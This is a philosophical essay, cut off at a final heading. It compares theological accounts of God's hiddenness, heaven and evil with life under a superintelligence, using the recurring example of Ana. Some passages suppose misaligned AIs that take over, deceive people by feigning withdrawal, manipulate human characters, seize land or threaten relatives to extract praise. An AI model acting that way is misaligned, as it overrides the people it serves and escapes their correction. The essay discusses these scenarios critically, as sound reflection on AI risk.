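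Hiddenness also makes suffering harder to explain. If God permits it for reasons people can't understand, one would expect at least a clear assurance that God loves them and has a reason. Parents can't explain a vaccination to a toddler, but they hold her hand. Many people suffer without any such assurance.

### The best of both worlds?

Kirk Lougheed, who has defended anti-theism, suggests that God's hiddenness may be an advantage. If God's existence were obvious, the lone sailor could never feel that she was alone. But if God existed and hid, she could feel entirely alone and still have everything believers hope for, including justice and life after death. Lougheed writes in *On the Axiology of a Hidden God* that a hidden God would combine the goods of theism with the *experience* of the goods of atheism. This would give a good God a reason to hide.

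Lougheed then finds a gap in his own argument. If God's existence were obvious, a woman dying of cancer would know that her pain was not pointless and that death was not the end. If God hides, both may still be true, but she can't be sure until she dies. Lougheed can't find a principled way to weigh the sailor's experience of solitude against the dying woman's comfort, so he calls the comparison a stalemate.

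The sailor's experience also may not be worth much if it is false. She went to sea to *be* alone, and feeling alone while someone watched her would be a poor substitute. She might prefer not to find out, but not knowing wouldn't give her what she wanted.

### A God who gave power away

Lougheed's God is hidden but keeps all of God's power. Jewish mystics imagined a more drastic restraint. Isaac Luria, who taught in Safed in Galilee in the sixteenth century, held that God originally filled everything and had to contract to make room for a world. The Hebrew word for this contraction is *tzimtzum*.

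The German-Jewish philosopher Hans Jonas took up the idea in a 1984 lecture on God after Auschwitz, where the Nazis had murdered his mother. He argued that nobody can still hold that God is all-powerful, perfectly good and even partly intelligible to human beings all at once, and he gave up the claim that God is all-powerful. In his version of the story, God surrendered all power over the physical world when creating it. God still cares about what happens and can suffer because of it, but only creatures can change the course of events.

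Jonas considered the milder view that God still has the power but refrains from using it. He rejected it because he thought a good God who could have stopped the murders would sometimes have broken his own rule of restraint to do so.

JCRelations' *Powerlessness of God* observes that Jonas's account seems to clear God of responsibility for evil. It may not clear God completely, since God still chose to make a world that God could never rescue. Jonas called his lecture speculative, and many believers would find his account hard to accept, because a God with no power over the world can't promise that justice will win. But he saw that failing to help is much harder to excuse in a being that has the power to help.

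### Better rules, then silence

Around the end of 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky described in *What I Think, If Not Why* how a good superintelligence might hold back. It would improve the rules the world works by, then become as "silent as the laws of Nature once were", and vanish once people no longer needed it.

He explains the reasons in *Free to Optimize*. People who trust that help will come may stop making an effort, like some heirs to large fortunes. Help can also break the link between what people choose and what happens to them. Suppose an AI makes sure you have at least a million dollars this year. It predicts that you will earn $999,750, so it gives you $250. It would have given you the whole million if it had predicted that you would earn nothing. A second AI gives you a million dollars regardless and lets you earn $999,750 on top. Yudkowsky thinks the second AI interferes less with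 your life, although it gives you four thousand times as much, because every dollar you earn makes you a dollar richer.

The first AI affects your income in the same way that the standby robot affected Ana's fence. Yudkowsky's solution is a world with rules that are stable and simple enough for people to use for their own ends. He points out that engineers learn how gravity works and design aeroplanes accordingly, rather than praying to gravity to spare them. Hick also prefers general laws to constant adjustments, but he wants those laws to allow serious dangers, whereas Yudkowsky wants a "nicer place to live".

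A reader of *Free to Optimize* objected that the improved rules might be so complicated that applying them would take intelligence. For example, a rule that no child ever drowns is easy to state, but enforcing it would require something that watches every pond and recognises a child in trouble. People would then be dealing with a mind again.

Yudkowsky has a related complaint about Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which enormously capable AIs called Minds run a rich and pleasant civilisation. He thinks the Minds have displaced the humans as the main characters. He says the same of the lion Aslan in the Narnia stories, who could have defeated the White Witch without the four children. In his view, giving people small jobs that a Mind could do better in an instant wouldn't solve the problem. His objection would apply to Ana's bird counting if the superintelligence could easily count the birds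 itself.

However, Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence's values to come from what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection, so he didn't want programmers to build in his own preference that it step back. People might decide they wanted it to stay and look after them.

### A climber and his rescuer

Ana's grandson, now grown up, is climbing a sea cliff without a rope. The superintelligence has a drone behind the headland that will catch him if he falls but won't intervene before then. He still has to find every hold, and he will reach the top only if he climbs well. The drone removes only the danger of death. If it also nudged him back onto the rock whenever his foot slipped, it would be taking over the climb. Most climbers use a rope to remove the same danger, and people still count their climbs as achievements, so it seems a supreme power could protect people and still leave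 them plenty to do.

But a climber chooses, checks and ties his own rope, while the drone belongs to a superintelligence that can change its mind. Next year it might forbid climbing or stop catching people. Even if it never does, he climbs only because it lets him, which republicans would call domination. Jonas's God can't take back the power to intervene, and neither could Yudkowsky's superintelligence once it had vanished. But then nobody would catch Ana's grandson, or stop someone else from building a worse superintelligence. People who want a power that can rescue them from anything have to live with the risk that it will use that power to interfere.

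Ana's grandson would also probably know about the drone, because people would have heard about a superintelligence in the news, whereas nobody watched God make the world. The superintelligence could put itself at Hick's epistemic distance only by making everyone forget it or by pretending to have gone. Yudkowsky rules out this sort of deception because people want to steer their own lives, not just to believe that they do. But if Ana's grandson knows the drone will catch him, he may try climbs he would otherwise have the sense to avoid, just as banks take bigger risks when they expect a bailout.

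People would know the superintelligence was there, but this might matter less than Hick and Murray would expect. A girl can still learn to ride a bicycle while her father watches from a bench. Murray worries about a God who promises heaven and threatens hell, and a superintelligence that only caught falling climbers would make no such promises or threats. If it also punished people for lying, Kant's worry that people would obey out of fear, like figures in a puppet show, would apply again.

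The superintelligence could discourage recklessness by catching only some of the people who fell. But if it let Ana's grandson die, she would be right to blame it. A lifeguard can't excuse letting a man drown by saying that the other swimmers will be more careful now. Hick can hope that God will compensate the dead, but a superintelligence probably couldn't bring her grandson back. It also couldn't plead, as Jonas's God could, that it had no power to help.

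A good superintelligence would therefore have more reason to hold back when people could recover from their mistakes. It could let a student fail an exam or a café go out of business, but it should catch a falling climber. Illness is a harder case. If the superintelligence sends drones to cure every fever, doctors have nothing left to do. If it teaches doctors the cure and leaves the work to them, they keep a worthwhile job, but a patient will sometimes die because a doctor was slow. Patients would probably choose the drones, and it is hard to say they would be wrong.

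### Restraint without concern

Hick's God holds back because he wants people to become good, and Yudkowsky's superintelligence would hold back because people want to run their own lives. An indifferent AI would care about neither. It might still leave Ana's grandson alone on his cliff, where he would have more freedom to climb than under a kind superintelligence, but also a greater chance of dying. If the AI had a use for the limestone in the cliff, it would have no reason to keep leaving him alone.

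Such an AI might hold back for its own reasons, such as to leave people enough to keep producing, like the rational autocrat that Thompson's model borrows from the economist Mancur Olson. That would protect the farmer's seed corn, but not climbing or anything else the autocrat had no use for. People couldn't count on it becoming kinder with time either. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky expected that an AI able to improve itself would, by default, end up with the wrong values and then make them permanent.

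A friendly AI would care about people but might not care much about their independence. It might keep them away from danger, much as a family that loves its dog still fences the garden. A hostile AI might withdraw for a while to find out who would rebel when they thought it had gone.

Ten years of silence from the superintelligence wouldn't be enough to show Ana that it respected her wish to be left alone, because an indifferent one could be just as silent. She would need other evidence before relying on it to spare her pear trees.

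## Would a life in which everything is provided stay worth living?

Hick thinks God holds back on Earth so that people can grow up, but God would no longer need to do so in heaven. Christians traditionally believe that the people God saves will live there for ever without hunger, illness or danger. Nobody will need their work. People have thought harder about heaven than about any other life in which everything is provided, and many have worried about whether anyone could go on enjoying it.

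### Three hundred years of being forty-two

The English philosopher Bernard Williams thought that any endless life would go wrong. His 1973 essay *The Makropulos Case* takes its name from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, whose father, a court physician, gave her a potion that has kept her aged 42 for three hundred years. Nothing interests her any more, and singing seems no better to her than silence. She refuses another dose and dies.

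Williams thought the same would happen to anyone who lived forever. He distinguished desires that matter only if a person is going to be alive anyway, such as the wish not to have toothache, from desires that give her a reason to stay alive, such as the wish to finish a novel or see a daughter grow up. He argued that a person with a settled character would eventually run out of the second kind and become bored. She could escape by becoming someone with different interests each time the old ones ran out. But after enough changes, the person living in a thousand years would have so little in common with her that she couldn't look forward to that life as her own.

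The American philosopher John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that Williams had overlooked pleasures people can repeat. According to a summary on the website Against Professional Philosophy (2020), Fischer accepts that some pleasures exhaust themselves. A man who swims the Channel to prove that he can may never want to do it again. But he argues that people can enjoy other pleasures endlessly if they space them out. Most people who love curry, for example, still want it at fifty.

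Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, add that people also want things for others. A father may want a cookie for himself, or he may want his daughter to have one. Desires for other people might be harder to exhaust, though if everyone already had everything, there would be less to want for them.

According to the philosopher Gorman, critics often complain that Williams demands more of an endless life than of an ordinary one. A nine-year-old girl who lives for ponies may be a contented accountant at fifty, and nobody thinks she would have been better off dying at nine. Gorman reads Williams in a way that avoids this complaint, but concludes that even the best version of the argument shows only that, while some people with unusual psychological features might enjoy living forever, nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them.

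Betting on an endless life looks less frightening if you can choose to stop living. Elina could refuse her next dose of the elixir, whereas nobody leaves the traditional heaven. Fischer gives good reasons to doubt that an endless life *must* be boring, but nobody has lived much past 120, so we can't know whether a favourite song would still please anyone after ten thousand years.

### Seeing God

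Christians have usually thought that heaven offers something better than bodily pleasures. Aquinas thought this was seeing God, by which he meant knowing what God is and not just that God exists. In *Of God and His Creatures*, a translation of his *Summa Contra Gentiles*, he goes through people's natural desires and argues that this vision leaves every one "wholly laid to rest." The desire to stay alive, for example, can make people timid and unwilling to exert themselves, but the redeemed have that desire satisfied because nothing can hurt them.

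Aquinas sees that so much rest in heaven might become dull. He answers that nothing can grow tedious while people still look at it with wonder, and that they will never stop wondering at God because no created mind can fully understand him. He adds that they won't wish for something better, because they will see clearly that nothing is.

Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop in what is now Turkey, thought that the desire for God would go on forever. In Exodus, Moses asks to see God's face and God refuses. Gregory reads the refusal as God's way of granting the request, because really seeing God means that we "never cease to desire him" (as translated in *Moses and the Vision of God*). He thought people could grow in goodness without end, and that perhaps their perfection consists in growing.

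This gives Gregory an answer to Williams. In his account, the redeemed change forever but always keep one desire, so a woman would still be pursuing in a million years what she is pursuing today.

Both replies depend on God being infinitely good. If what people saw in heaven had limited worth, they might come to understand it completely or think of something better, and Aquinas's argument would fail. Gregory's climbers, too, would then eventually reach the top. They could put off arriving by covering half the remaining distance every century, but the steps would soon be too small to care about. An endless supply of something ordinary, such as numbers to count, wouldn't help either, because nobody would want to spend eternity on it.

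A sceptic might object that people with finite minds could tire even of an infinite God. Aquinas and Gregory both think God enlarges people's capacity to receive him. But then God has to change people to keep them happy, and Williams would ask how much they can change and still be themselves.

### Free but unable to sin

Christians also traditionally hold that the redeemed are free but can't sin. This is awkward because many of them explain evil by saying that God couldn't give people free will and also guarantee that they would never misuse it. *Is There Freedom in Heaven?* (Sennett, 1999) sets out the dilemma. If people in heaven are free and certain to do no wrong, then freedom doesn't require the risk of evil, and God could have avoided that risk on Earth. If they aren't free, then heaven lacks the good that was supposed to justify the risk.

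The philosopher John Donnelly thinks that the redeemed can sin and could be evicted from heaven for it. Pawl and Timpe (2009), in *Incompatibilism, Sin, and Free Will in Heaven*, reject the possibility of eviction with an argument from Augustine. If two people enjoy the same delights, but one knows she will keep them forever and the other knows he might be thrown out, she is plainly happier. Heaven is supposed to be the happiest state there is, so someone who might be thrown out can't be in heaven.

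Sennett's own answer is that people can act freely even when their characters leave them only one option, as long as they formed those characters through earlier choices that could have gone either way. He gives the example of a woman who chose to be honest at critical points in her life when she could have lied. After years of practice, she tells the truth without thinking about it, but her honesty is still free because she made herself honest. In the same way, the redeemed can't sin because of the people they chose to become on Earth.

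If Sennett is right, God couldn't have started people in heaven. They first need a time on Earth when they can choose badly, because otherwise their good characters wouldn't be their own work.

Pawl and Timpe largely agree. They observe that they couldn't torture a child for a nickel, because they see no good reason to, and that this doesn't make them any less free. But Sennett thinks that people's characters determine everything they do in heaven, while Pawl and Timpe think that a perfect character still leaves people many choices. A woman could sing in the choir or play the harp, and she could pray for all her descendants or for one friend.

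A person in heaven could even go on improving. A man who stopped drinking last week and a man who stopped twenty years ago are both sober, but the second has a firmer hold on his sobriety. Pawl and Timpe suggest that there may be no limit to how firmly people can hold on to what is good.

The obvious objection is that hardly anyone dies with a character that makes every sin unthinkable. Sennett suggests that God supplies whatever is missing, and that people in effect give permission for this by spending their lives trying to be good. Pawl and Timpe think people might finish forming their character in purgatory. Babies who die are harder to account for, because they have formed no character and given no permission, and Pawl and Timpe hold that even God couldn't give people a perfect character outright and keep them free.

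Pawl and Timpe (2013), in *Heavenly Freedom*, defend their view that the freedom of the redeemed depends on choices the redeemed made earlier. They are replying to Steven Cowan, who holds that people can be free even if something determines all their choices. Matheson (2017), in *Tracing and heavenly freedom*, argues that earlier choices can't be the basis of this freedom, and prefers to say that the redeemed are able to sin. Noia (2018), in *In the Beatific Vision, Both Freedom and Necessity*, draws on Pawl and Timpe's account to explain how Aquinas could hold that people in heaven can't help loving God and yet love him freely.

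The nickel example is convincing. It is hard to believe that Pawl and Timpe would gain any freedom worth having if they became able to torture a child. But their account does less to explain why God allows so much evil on Earth. People could form honest characters by resisting the temptation to tell small lies, without anyone needing to be capable of murder.

### A world with nothing left to do

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom asks what people would live for if a superintelligence turned out well. He imagines a "post-instrumental" world, where nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. The Independent compares this with the old story of a land where the walls were made of sausages and it rained cheese. By a medieval peasant's standards, people with full refrigerators already live in such a land. They still have things to do, though, partly because keeping the refrigerators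 full takes human work.

Hammerton (2024) explains in a review, also titled *Deep Utopia*, that Bostrom's main worry is "deep redundancy", in which even the things people do for their own benefit become unnecessary. People don't have to exercise or study, because tiny robots condition their bodies while they sleep and an AI can edit the knowledge into their brains. Bostrom is less worried about people losing their jobs, which he calls "shallow redundancy", and thinks a culture of hobbies, art and conversation could deal with it.

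Bostrom deals with boredom much as Fischer does. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* quotes his remark that your 162,330th cup of tea, on your two-hundredth birthday, may be no less valuable than one you had a century earlier. If great art ran out, he suggests, people could adjust what they find interesting and enjoy finer and finer distinctions. This is like Gregory's climbers covering half of the remaining distance each century. The adjustment would prevent boredom, but the distinctions might matter less and less.

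An AI could design challenges for people who want a purpose, or people could give one another something to do. For example, if one person promises to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest, the friend has a reason to climb it. Astral Codex Ten finds this a little gimmicky, and also doubts that sport would stay exciting if a computer could predict exactly how much each weightlifter would lift. *All Play and No Work?* (2025) argues against retreating into a "utopia of games" and says that the threat to meaning gives us some reason to slow AI development. Agatonović's (2025) article on Bostrom's book points out that people have traditionally found fulfillment through work.

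Ritual is the most durable of Bostrom's suggestions. A robot can't fast for you on Yom Kippur, and if your grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, only they can do it. Astral Codex Ten asks how people could pray if they had no unmet needs. They could still give thanks and praise, which is what Christians expect the redeemed to do for ever.

Bostrom also discusses Metz's theory of meaning, which requires people to be oriented towards the good in a way that produces something valuable. If AI does everything better, people can't meet this condition. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate what is good. Christians have long believed something similar about heaven, where God doesn't need the redeemed and yet their lives are as good as lives can be. But the redeemed love a God of infinite worth, while Bostrom's utopians would love finite goods such as Shakespeare and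 tea. Hammerton accepts that the utopians' lives could be full of beauty and pleasure, but objects that Bostrom doesn't explain how to weigh this against any meaning they lack.

### Kept comfortable by a misaligned AI

Bostrom mentions zones without the utopia's protections, where a climber who fell into a crevasse would really die. Astral Codex Ten points out that somebody would have to decide whether to save a climber who changed her mind as she fell, so politics might still give people something worthwhile to do. Minsky's lucky pets would have no such politics, and if a friendly but misaligned AI kept Ana comfortable, the AI would decide whether such zones existed.

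Fischer's reply to Williams applies easily to Ana. It requires only pleasures that return at decent intervals, as they always have at her estuary. The geese leave in spring, and she is glad to see them in October. If the AI produced geese whenever she wanted them, she might soon tire of them, so she would need either self-control or an AI that sometimes refused.

What Aquinas and Gregory say about God isn't true of the AI, because the AI doesn't have infinite worth. It might be too complicated for people ever to understand, but that wouldn't make it worthy of wonder. If Ana believes in God, she can still hope to see him, and the AI would then have little to do with her deepest happiness, even if it kept her comfortable.

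Ana would also resemble the man in Augustine's argument who might be thrown out of heaven. A friendly AI could someday put its other aims first, and an indifferent one that kept people comfortable for its own purposes would stop once their comfort no longer served them. She could still enjoy her tea, since people have always enjoyed things they might lose. But Augustine thought perfect happiness required certainty that it would last, and Ana couldn't be certain of keeping her comfort.

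The arguments about freedom in heaven matter most if the AI can influence people's character. Pawl and Timpe describe a man called Smith who is prone to adultery. His wife knows which situations would tempt him and keeps him out of all of them. Smith never strays, but that doesn't make him faithful. An AI that arranged everybody's day could prevent all crime in a town the same way, and might do so without making anyone there a better person.

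The AI could also shape people's characters directly. Sennett discusses Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, in which the government manipulates people before birth so they will want the lives it has planned for them. These people do what they want, but Sennett considers them unfree because they had no control over how their characters were formed. Even many philosophers who think determined choices can be free deny that choices produced by this sort of manipulation are free.

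Suppose Ana was already an adult when the AI took over. If she can't bring herself to fake a bird count, this is because of choices she made. Her great-granddaughter, whom the AI has taught since birth, might be just as honest and just as content. But if the AI settled every choice that made her honest, then by Sennett's standard her honesty isn't free. Parents shape their children's characters too, but only partly, because children get other ideas from friends, ignore advice and sometimes choose badly. For her honesty to be free, the great-granddaughter would need some of the same chance to make her own mistakes.

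Sennett's idea that people can give God permission to complete their characters suggests that an AI could help without taking over. If Ana's neighbour has tried for years to stop drinking and asks the AI to remove the craving, his sobriety is at least partly his own achievement. If the AI removes the craving unasked, for its own reasons, he may be just as glad, but he can't claim his sobriety as an achievement.

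An AI that could change people's desires would also bring back Williams's dilemma. If Ana tired of the geese after three hundred years, the AI could make them delight her again, and it could do the same whenever anything else bored her. After enough adjustments, the woman watching the estuary might have nothing in common with Ana except a fondness for geese, which the AI had given her.

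## How should one live under a power that is indifferent or cruel?

Augustine's happy people in heaven can relax because a good God has promised to keep them there. Other religious writers have thought about people who lack that assurance because whoever runs their world seems unjust, ignorant or indifferent to them. These writers' advice would suit Ana better if her superintelligence turned out to be misaligned.

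### Job and his friends

Ancient History Sourcebook's *The Book of Job* gives the text of the Hebrew Bible's main discussion of why innocent people suffer. The text probably dates from the sixth or fifth century BC. Job is a rich and upright man. Satan, here a member of God's court, suggests that Job is good only because God rewards him, and God lets Satan test him. Job loses his animals, his ten children and his health, and nobody tells him why.

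Three friends come to comfort Job. They sit on the ground with him for a week without speaking, which is the kindest thing they do. Then they argue that because God is just, Job must have sinned. By their third round of speeches, Eliphaz accuses him of refusing bread to the hungry, with no evidence except Job's suffering. *The Suffering of Innocents, Martin Buber, and a Covenantal Reading* (2025) points out that this reasoning overrides what the friends knew about Job from their own experience.

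Job calls his friends "worthless physicians" and asks whether they mean to tell lies on God's behalf. He wants a trial, but God would be both accuser and judge, as Alimi emphasises, and Job complains that "there is no umpire between us". At other times he is sure that he has a witness in heaven who will vouch for him. Readers disagree about who this witness is, but if it is God, Job is appealing to God against God.

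According to *Job and the Bible's Theo-Political Divide* (2019), Job's friends assume that God is perfect, so their duty is to accept whatever God does. Job's approach assumes that God means well but can make mistakes and change his mind, so his duty is to tell God when something looks wrong. Job's protest therefore makes sense only if God might listen.

People under a superintelligence could easily reason like Job's friends. If it took away Ana's neighbour's house, they might say that it is far wiser than they are, so he must have deserved it. They would also have a selfish reason to believe this, since it would mean their own houses were safe.

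### An answer about ostriches

God finally speaks from a whirlwind but says nothing about Job's case. He asks, "Where were you when I laid the foundation of the earth?" He describes rain falling on a desert where nobody lives, an ostrich that forgets someone might step on her eggs, and Leviathan, a sea monster that laughs at javelins.

God tells Job that feeble human beings can't judge a mighty God. Harvey (2022), in *Questions on the Book of Job*, calls this an ad hominem argument, because it attacks Job's right to complain without answering the complaint. He notes that Job had already used the same argument in reverse when he said it was unfair for a mighty God to judge feeble human beings.

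Job's last words don't settle what he thinks of living under such a power, because the Hebrew is obscure. In most English translations, he despises himself and repents "in dust and ashes". Bible Odyssey's *Job's Last Words* explains that the verb translated as "despise" lacks an object, and that the one translated as "repent" can mean being sorry, changing one's mind or being consoled. It lists four possible readings, from sarcasm to sincere humility.

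In TIPs' *new interpretation of Job 42:6*, Edward Greenstein explains his translation of the line: "That is why I am fed up; I take pity on 'dust and ashes!'" He takes "dust and ashes" to mean humanity. On his reading, Job decides that God has power but no interest in justice, refuses to accept this, and turns his sympathy to other people.

Fox (2013), in *God's Answer and Job's Response*, defends the traditional translation and thinks Job regrets having spoken without knowledge. But Fox doesn't think God has treated Job justly. In his view, the book teaches people to stay loyal to God in the face of injustice, and God's care for wild creatures hints that he cares for people too. That hint offers little comfort to Job, whose children are dead, and God's care for the lions means that other animals are killed to feed them.

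The scholar Matitiahu Tsevat, whom Harvey quotes, thinks that the God of the whirlwind is neither just nor unjust, and that the world doesn't run on rewards and punishments. He concludes that people should do good because it is good, which they can do whatever the weather or God does to them.

After Job's reply, God tells Eliphaz that he is angry with him and two of the others because they have not spoken rightly about God, "as my servant Job has". God seems to have preferred Job's accusations to their defence of him, although Job's final speech might have pleased him instead. God then gives Job twice as many animals as before, and Job has ten more children, though Harvey remarks that the first ten are still dead.

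A superintelligence could make a speech like the one God makes to Job from the whirlwind, and much of it might be true. It might ask Ana whether she could design a fusion reactor or predict the tides a century ahead. She couldn't, but that wouldn't show that it was fair to drain her marsh. God also asks Job where he was when the earth's foundations were laid. If the superintelligence asked Ana the same question about its own foundations, she could answer that she was there, paying taxes to the council that approved the data centre.

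### Putting God on trial

After the Holocaust, many Jewish thinkers couldn't bear explanations like those of Job's friends. Irving Greenberg held that the murder of more than a million children had no redeeming meaning. Richard Rubenstein reasoned that if God was all-powerful and had chosen Israel, God was responsible for the Holocaust. Rubenstein could no longer believe in such a God. Protest theologians agree that God is responsible but go on speaking to him.

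Elie Wiesel, who was sent to Auschwitz as a boy, said he watched three learned rabbis put God on trial there. They found God guilty, then said their evening prayers. Wiesel turned the memory into a play, *The Trial of God*, set in 1649 after a massacre of Jews. The only character willing to defend God is an eloquent stranger called Sam, who turns out to be Satan. The Quran may do the reverse by giving the devil, Iblis, a complaint against God like Job's, as *Iblīs, Job, and the Problem of Evil* (2026) argues.

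John Roth, an American Christian philosopher, thinks history contains too much waste and cruelty for an all-powerful God to be perfectly good. Unlike Hans Jonas, who protected God's goodness by giving up God's power, Roth keeps God all-powerful. He thinks believers should protest because God could still do better. David Blumenthal, a rabbi and scholar, compares God to an abusive parent, though one who isn't always abusive. He thinks people should keep praying and say in their prayers what God has done to them.

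One could object that we would tell a woman with an abusive father to stop visiting him. Blumenthal can reply that nobody can get away from God, and that God has also given people much that they love. But accusing someone to his face works best if he can feel shame, or has at least made a promise you can hold him to. Wiesel's rabbis believed they had such a promise in God's covenant with their people.

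Ana could reasonably protest like this to a friendly superintelligence, which cares about her a little and might be sorry. An indifferent one wouldn't feel accused. It might still change its plans if her complaints interfered with its goals, but then she would be bargaining with it rather than putting it on trial.

### A blind god

The Gnostics, a varied group of early Christians and others, thought the world had faults because a foolish god had made it.

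*The Reality of the Rulers*, a Gnostic text in a modern rendering by Gnosticism Explained, calls the creator Yaldabaoth. He is blind, and out of conceit and ignorance he announces, "I am the only god". *I Am God and There is No Other!* (2016) points out that God says something very similar in Isaiah, and that Gnostic writers made it the boast of a foolish creator.

The true God is far above Yaldabaoth and had nothing to do with making this world. Sophia, a lesser divine being, tried to create something on her own and produced Yaldabaoth, a monster. He made human bodies, but people also carry something from the higher realm. If they learn where it came from, they can escape him. This knowledge is called *gnosis* in Greek. Gnosticism Explained's *The Secret Book of John* describes how Yaldabaoth and his forces do all they can to keep people from getting it.

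The Gnostics found meaning in loyalty to a God whom their ruler didn't know existed. In *The Reality of the Rulers*, for example, the rulers of the world come to rape Norea, a daughter of Eve, and say that her mother gave in to them. She tells them that they are lying and that she comes from above, then shouts for help to the God of everything. An angel comes down, and the rulers retreat.

Yaldabaoth resembles a misaligned AI more closely than the God of classical theism does. He is powerful, he is the product of someone's failed experiment, and he is wrong about what matters. But Norea's rescue by an angel depends on a higher God who can hear her. If Ana believes in God, she could see the superintelligence as the Gnostics saw Yaldabaoth, as a ruler with no claim on her deepest loyalty. If she doesn't, she can still call it a fool, but she shouldn't expect to be rescued as Norea was.

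She might also dislike the Gnostics' view that the physical world is a prison, which would make her dunlins part of it.

### Gods with better things to do

Epicurus, who taught in Athens around 300 BC, believed in gods but thought they left people alone. In his *Letter to Menoeceus*, he writes that most people are wrong to think the gods send disasters to the wicked and blessings to the good. He held that the gods are immortal and perfectly happy, and that they couldn't be perfectly happy if they had the worries of running the universe.

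Epicurus thought the gods' indifference was good news, because nobody had to fear their punishment or win their favor with sacrifices. In another translation of the letter, Perseids' *Vitae philosophorum*, he adds that the impious person is the one who believes what the crowd says about the gods, not the one who denies it. Without fear of the gods, people could pursue what he thought made life good, mostly modest pleasures, conversation and friends. He and his followers lived this way in a garden outside Athens.

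Epicurus's gods are harmless because they need nothing and never intervene in the world. An indifferent superintelligence would need land, electricity and perhaps limestone, so it might flatten Ana's house even if it had no more interest in her than those gods did. She could still follow Epicurus in refusing to grovel, since flattery wouldn't work on it, but she would have reason to fear it.

An Epicurean way of life would still be possible wherever a superintelligence left people alone. Epicureans also advised people to avoid attracting notice so that they could stay out of politics. The same advice might be sensible for anyone living near a superintelligence that destroys things.

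### Going to hell with Mill

Henry Mansel, a nineteenth-century English theologian, argued that God's goodness might be so far beyond human goodness that people can't judge God by their own standards. John Stuart Mill replied in 1865 that we shouldn't call God "good" unless the word means what it means when we apply it to people. He refused to call a being good in any other sense, and added that if it could send him to hell for refusing, "to hell I will go."

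Mill's point is partly about honesty. If a ruler's supposed goodness looks exactly like cruelty, calling it goodness only adds praise. Mansel could point to a toddler who can't see why her vaccination is good, but her parents are using "good" in its ordinary sense.

Ana could adopt Mill's refusal without hoping for anything. She might suffer greatly for it, and it would do nothing to the superintelligence. But Mill spoke only of his own punishment. If a hostile superintelligence threatened to hurt her grandson unless she praised it, she should probably praise it, knowing that she was lying.

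Bertrand Russell's 1903 essay "A Free Man's Worship" considers a universe with nobody in charge. He thought science had shown that people are the accidental result of colliding atoms, and that everything they achieve will perish with the solar system. The forces that will destroy them are enormously strong but can't think, while people can think and so can judge that the universe falls short. Russell thought that admiring power just because it will win was a kind of slavery.

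He also thought that endless anger at the universe kept people tied to it. He advised them to give up wanting what they can't have, somewhat as the Stoics did, and to keep their ideals. They could also be kind to one another, since they share the same fate and will not live long.

Some of Russell's consolation depends on the universe being mindless. People can feel superior to a storm because they understand it and it doesn't understand them. A superintelligence would understand Ana better than she understood it. Her only advantage might be that she cared about the right things, but the machine would presumably disagree, so she would have to argue for it.

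### What if the power is evil?

The British philosopher Stephen Law asks believers to imagine a god who is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly evil. Nearly everyone thinks the idea is absurd, because the world contains too much love and laughter. But Law points out that the usual explanations of why a good god allows evil can be reversed to explain why an evil god allows good. An evil god might give people free will because cruelty is worse when someone chooses it, and healthy young bodies so that they will suffer more as they lose them. Law challenges believers to say why a good god is much more likely than an evil one.

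William Lane Craig replies that believers don't infer God's goodness from the balance of good and bad in the world, so Law's comparison doesn't challenge their reasons. He also argues that evil makes sense only against a standard of goodness, which he thinks must lie in God. Others hold that evil is only a lack of good, so nothing could be perfectly evil. These replies depend on disputed theories, but someone who accepts one of them has an answer to Law.

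None of them would help Ana, because nobody thinks a machine must be good by definition or that a hostile one is impossible. She would learn as little from thirty years of full shops as from ten years of silence, since a hostile machine might only be getting her hopes up. She needs to look for something a good machine would do and a hostile one wouldn't, such as giving people a switch that really turned it off.

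### Might and right

Job's friends thought that God had a good reason for what he did, but theological voluntarists say that God doesn't need one. In their view, what God wills is good because God wills it, so if God had commanded theft, theft would have been right. The attraction of this view is that it places nothing, not even morality, above God.

Leibniz objected to the view that whatever God does is just because God does it. He argued that this view makes praising God pointless, because God would have deserved the same praise for doing the opposite. It also makes Job's complaint impossible to state, because Job can't have suffered an injustice if whatever God does is just.

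If God's power is what makes God's will good, then the will of anyone else with enough power should be good too. Thomas Hobbes came close to saying this about the right to rule. In *Leviathan* (1651), he based God's right to rule people, and to afflict them as he afflicted Job, on irresistible power. He added that if any man had had such power, there would have been no reason why he shouldn't rule as well. Hobbes named his book after the monster in Job, and *More Mortal than God* (Han, 2014) describes Hobbes's sovereign as a "mortal god" whose power nobody can contest. A superintelligence that had taken over would come closer than any king to having the irresistible power that Hobbes thought gave a right to rule.

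A voluntarist can reply that only God's will makes things good, and that a strong machine isn't God. But then something other than power must set God apart. If it is that God made us, then a creator who made people as food for space travellers would be right to feed them to the travellers. Robert Adams thought that only the commands of a *loving* God settle what is right. That is much more plausible, but it bases God's authority on love instead of power, and an indifferent superintelligence doesn't love us.

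Some people come close to worshipping power without any theology. Carlsmith, an American philosopher who writes about AI, finds that a few enthusiasts for unrestrained technology side with whatever wins. He considers the extreme version of this outlook and asks whether they would still side with the winner if it put people in ovens, or if it were a grey goo that ate their mothers.

### Deep atheism

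In *Deep atheism and AI risk*, Carlsmith calls the opposite attitude "deep atheism" and takes Eliezer Yudkowsky as his main example. He explains that a deep atheist stops believing in God, as an ordinary atheist does, and also stops expecting anything else to do God's job.

If a perfectly good God made everything, people can trust that whatever exists is ultimately good, even if they can't see how. Without God, they lose this reason for trust. Most ways the world could be are neither good nor evil, just as most arrangements of sand aren't castles. When his brother died at nineteen, Yudkowsky wrote that it made him angry, but that he did "not believe the universe to be evil".

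Deep atheists think intelligence is blank in the same way. It helps a mind get what it wants, but doesn't determine what it wants. Some philosophers hope that a superintelligence would discover moral truths and then give up a goal like making paperclips. Carlsmith replies that it might learn these truths and not care about them. People also do this when they agree that they ought to give more to charity but don't give more.

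Deep atheism gives people a reason not to trust a superintelligence by default, and it would have been most useful before anyone built one. It still allows some trust. Carlsmith notes that good evidence can justify trust, and that constant suspicion is tiring and has other drawbacks. Yudkowsky himself puts some trust in human hearts. In *Notes on deep atheism*, Nielsen (2025) explores a more hopeful attitude he calls "optimistic cosmism".

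Distrust can also be dangerous, because someone who trusts nothing may want to control everything. Carlsmith worries that deep atheists, much like the machines they fear, can end up wanting to rule the universe for its own good.

### Living without a higher court

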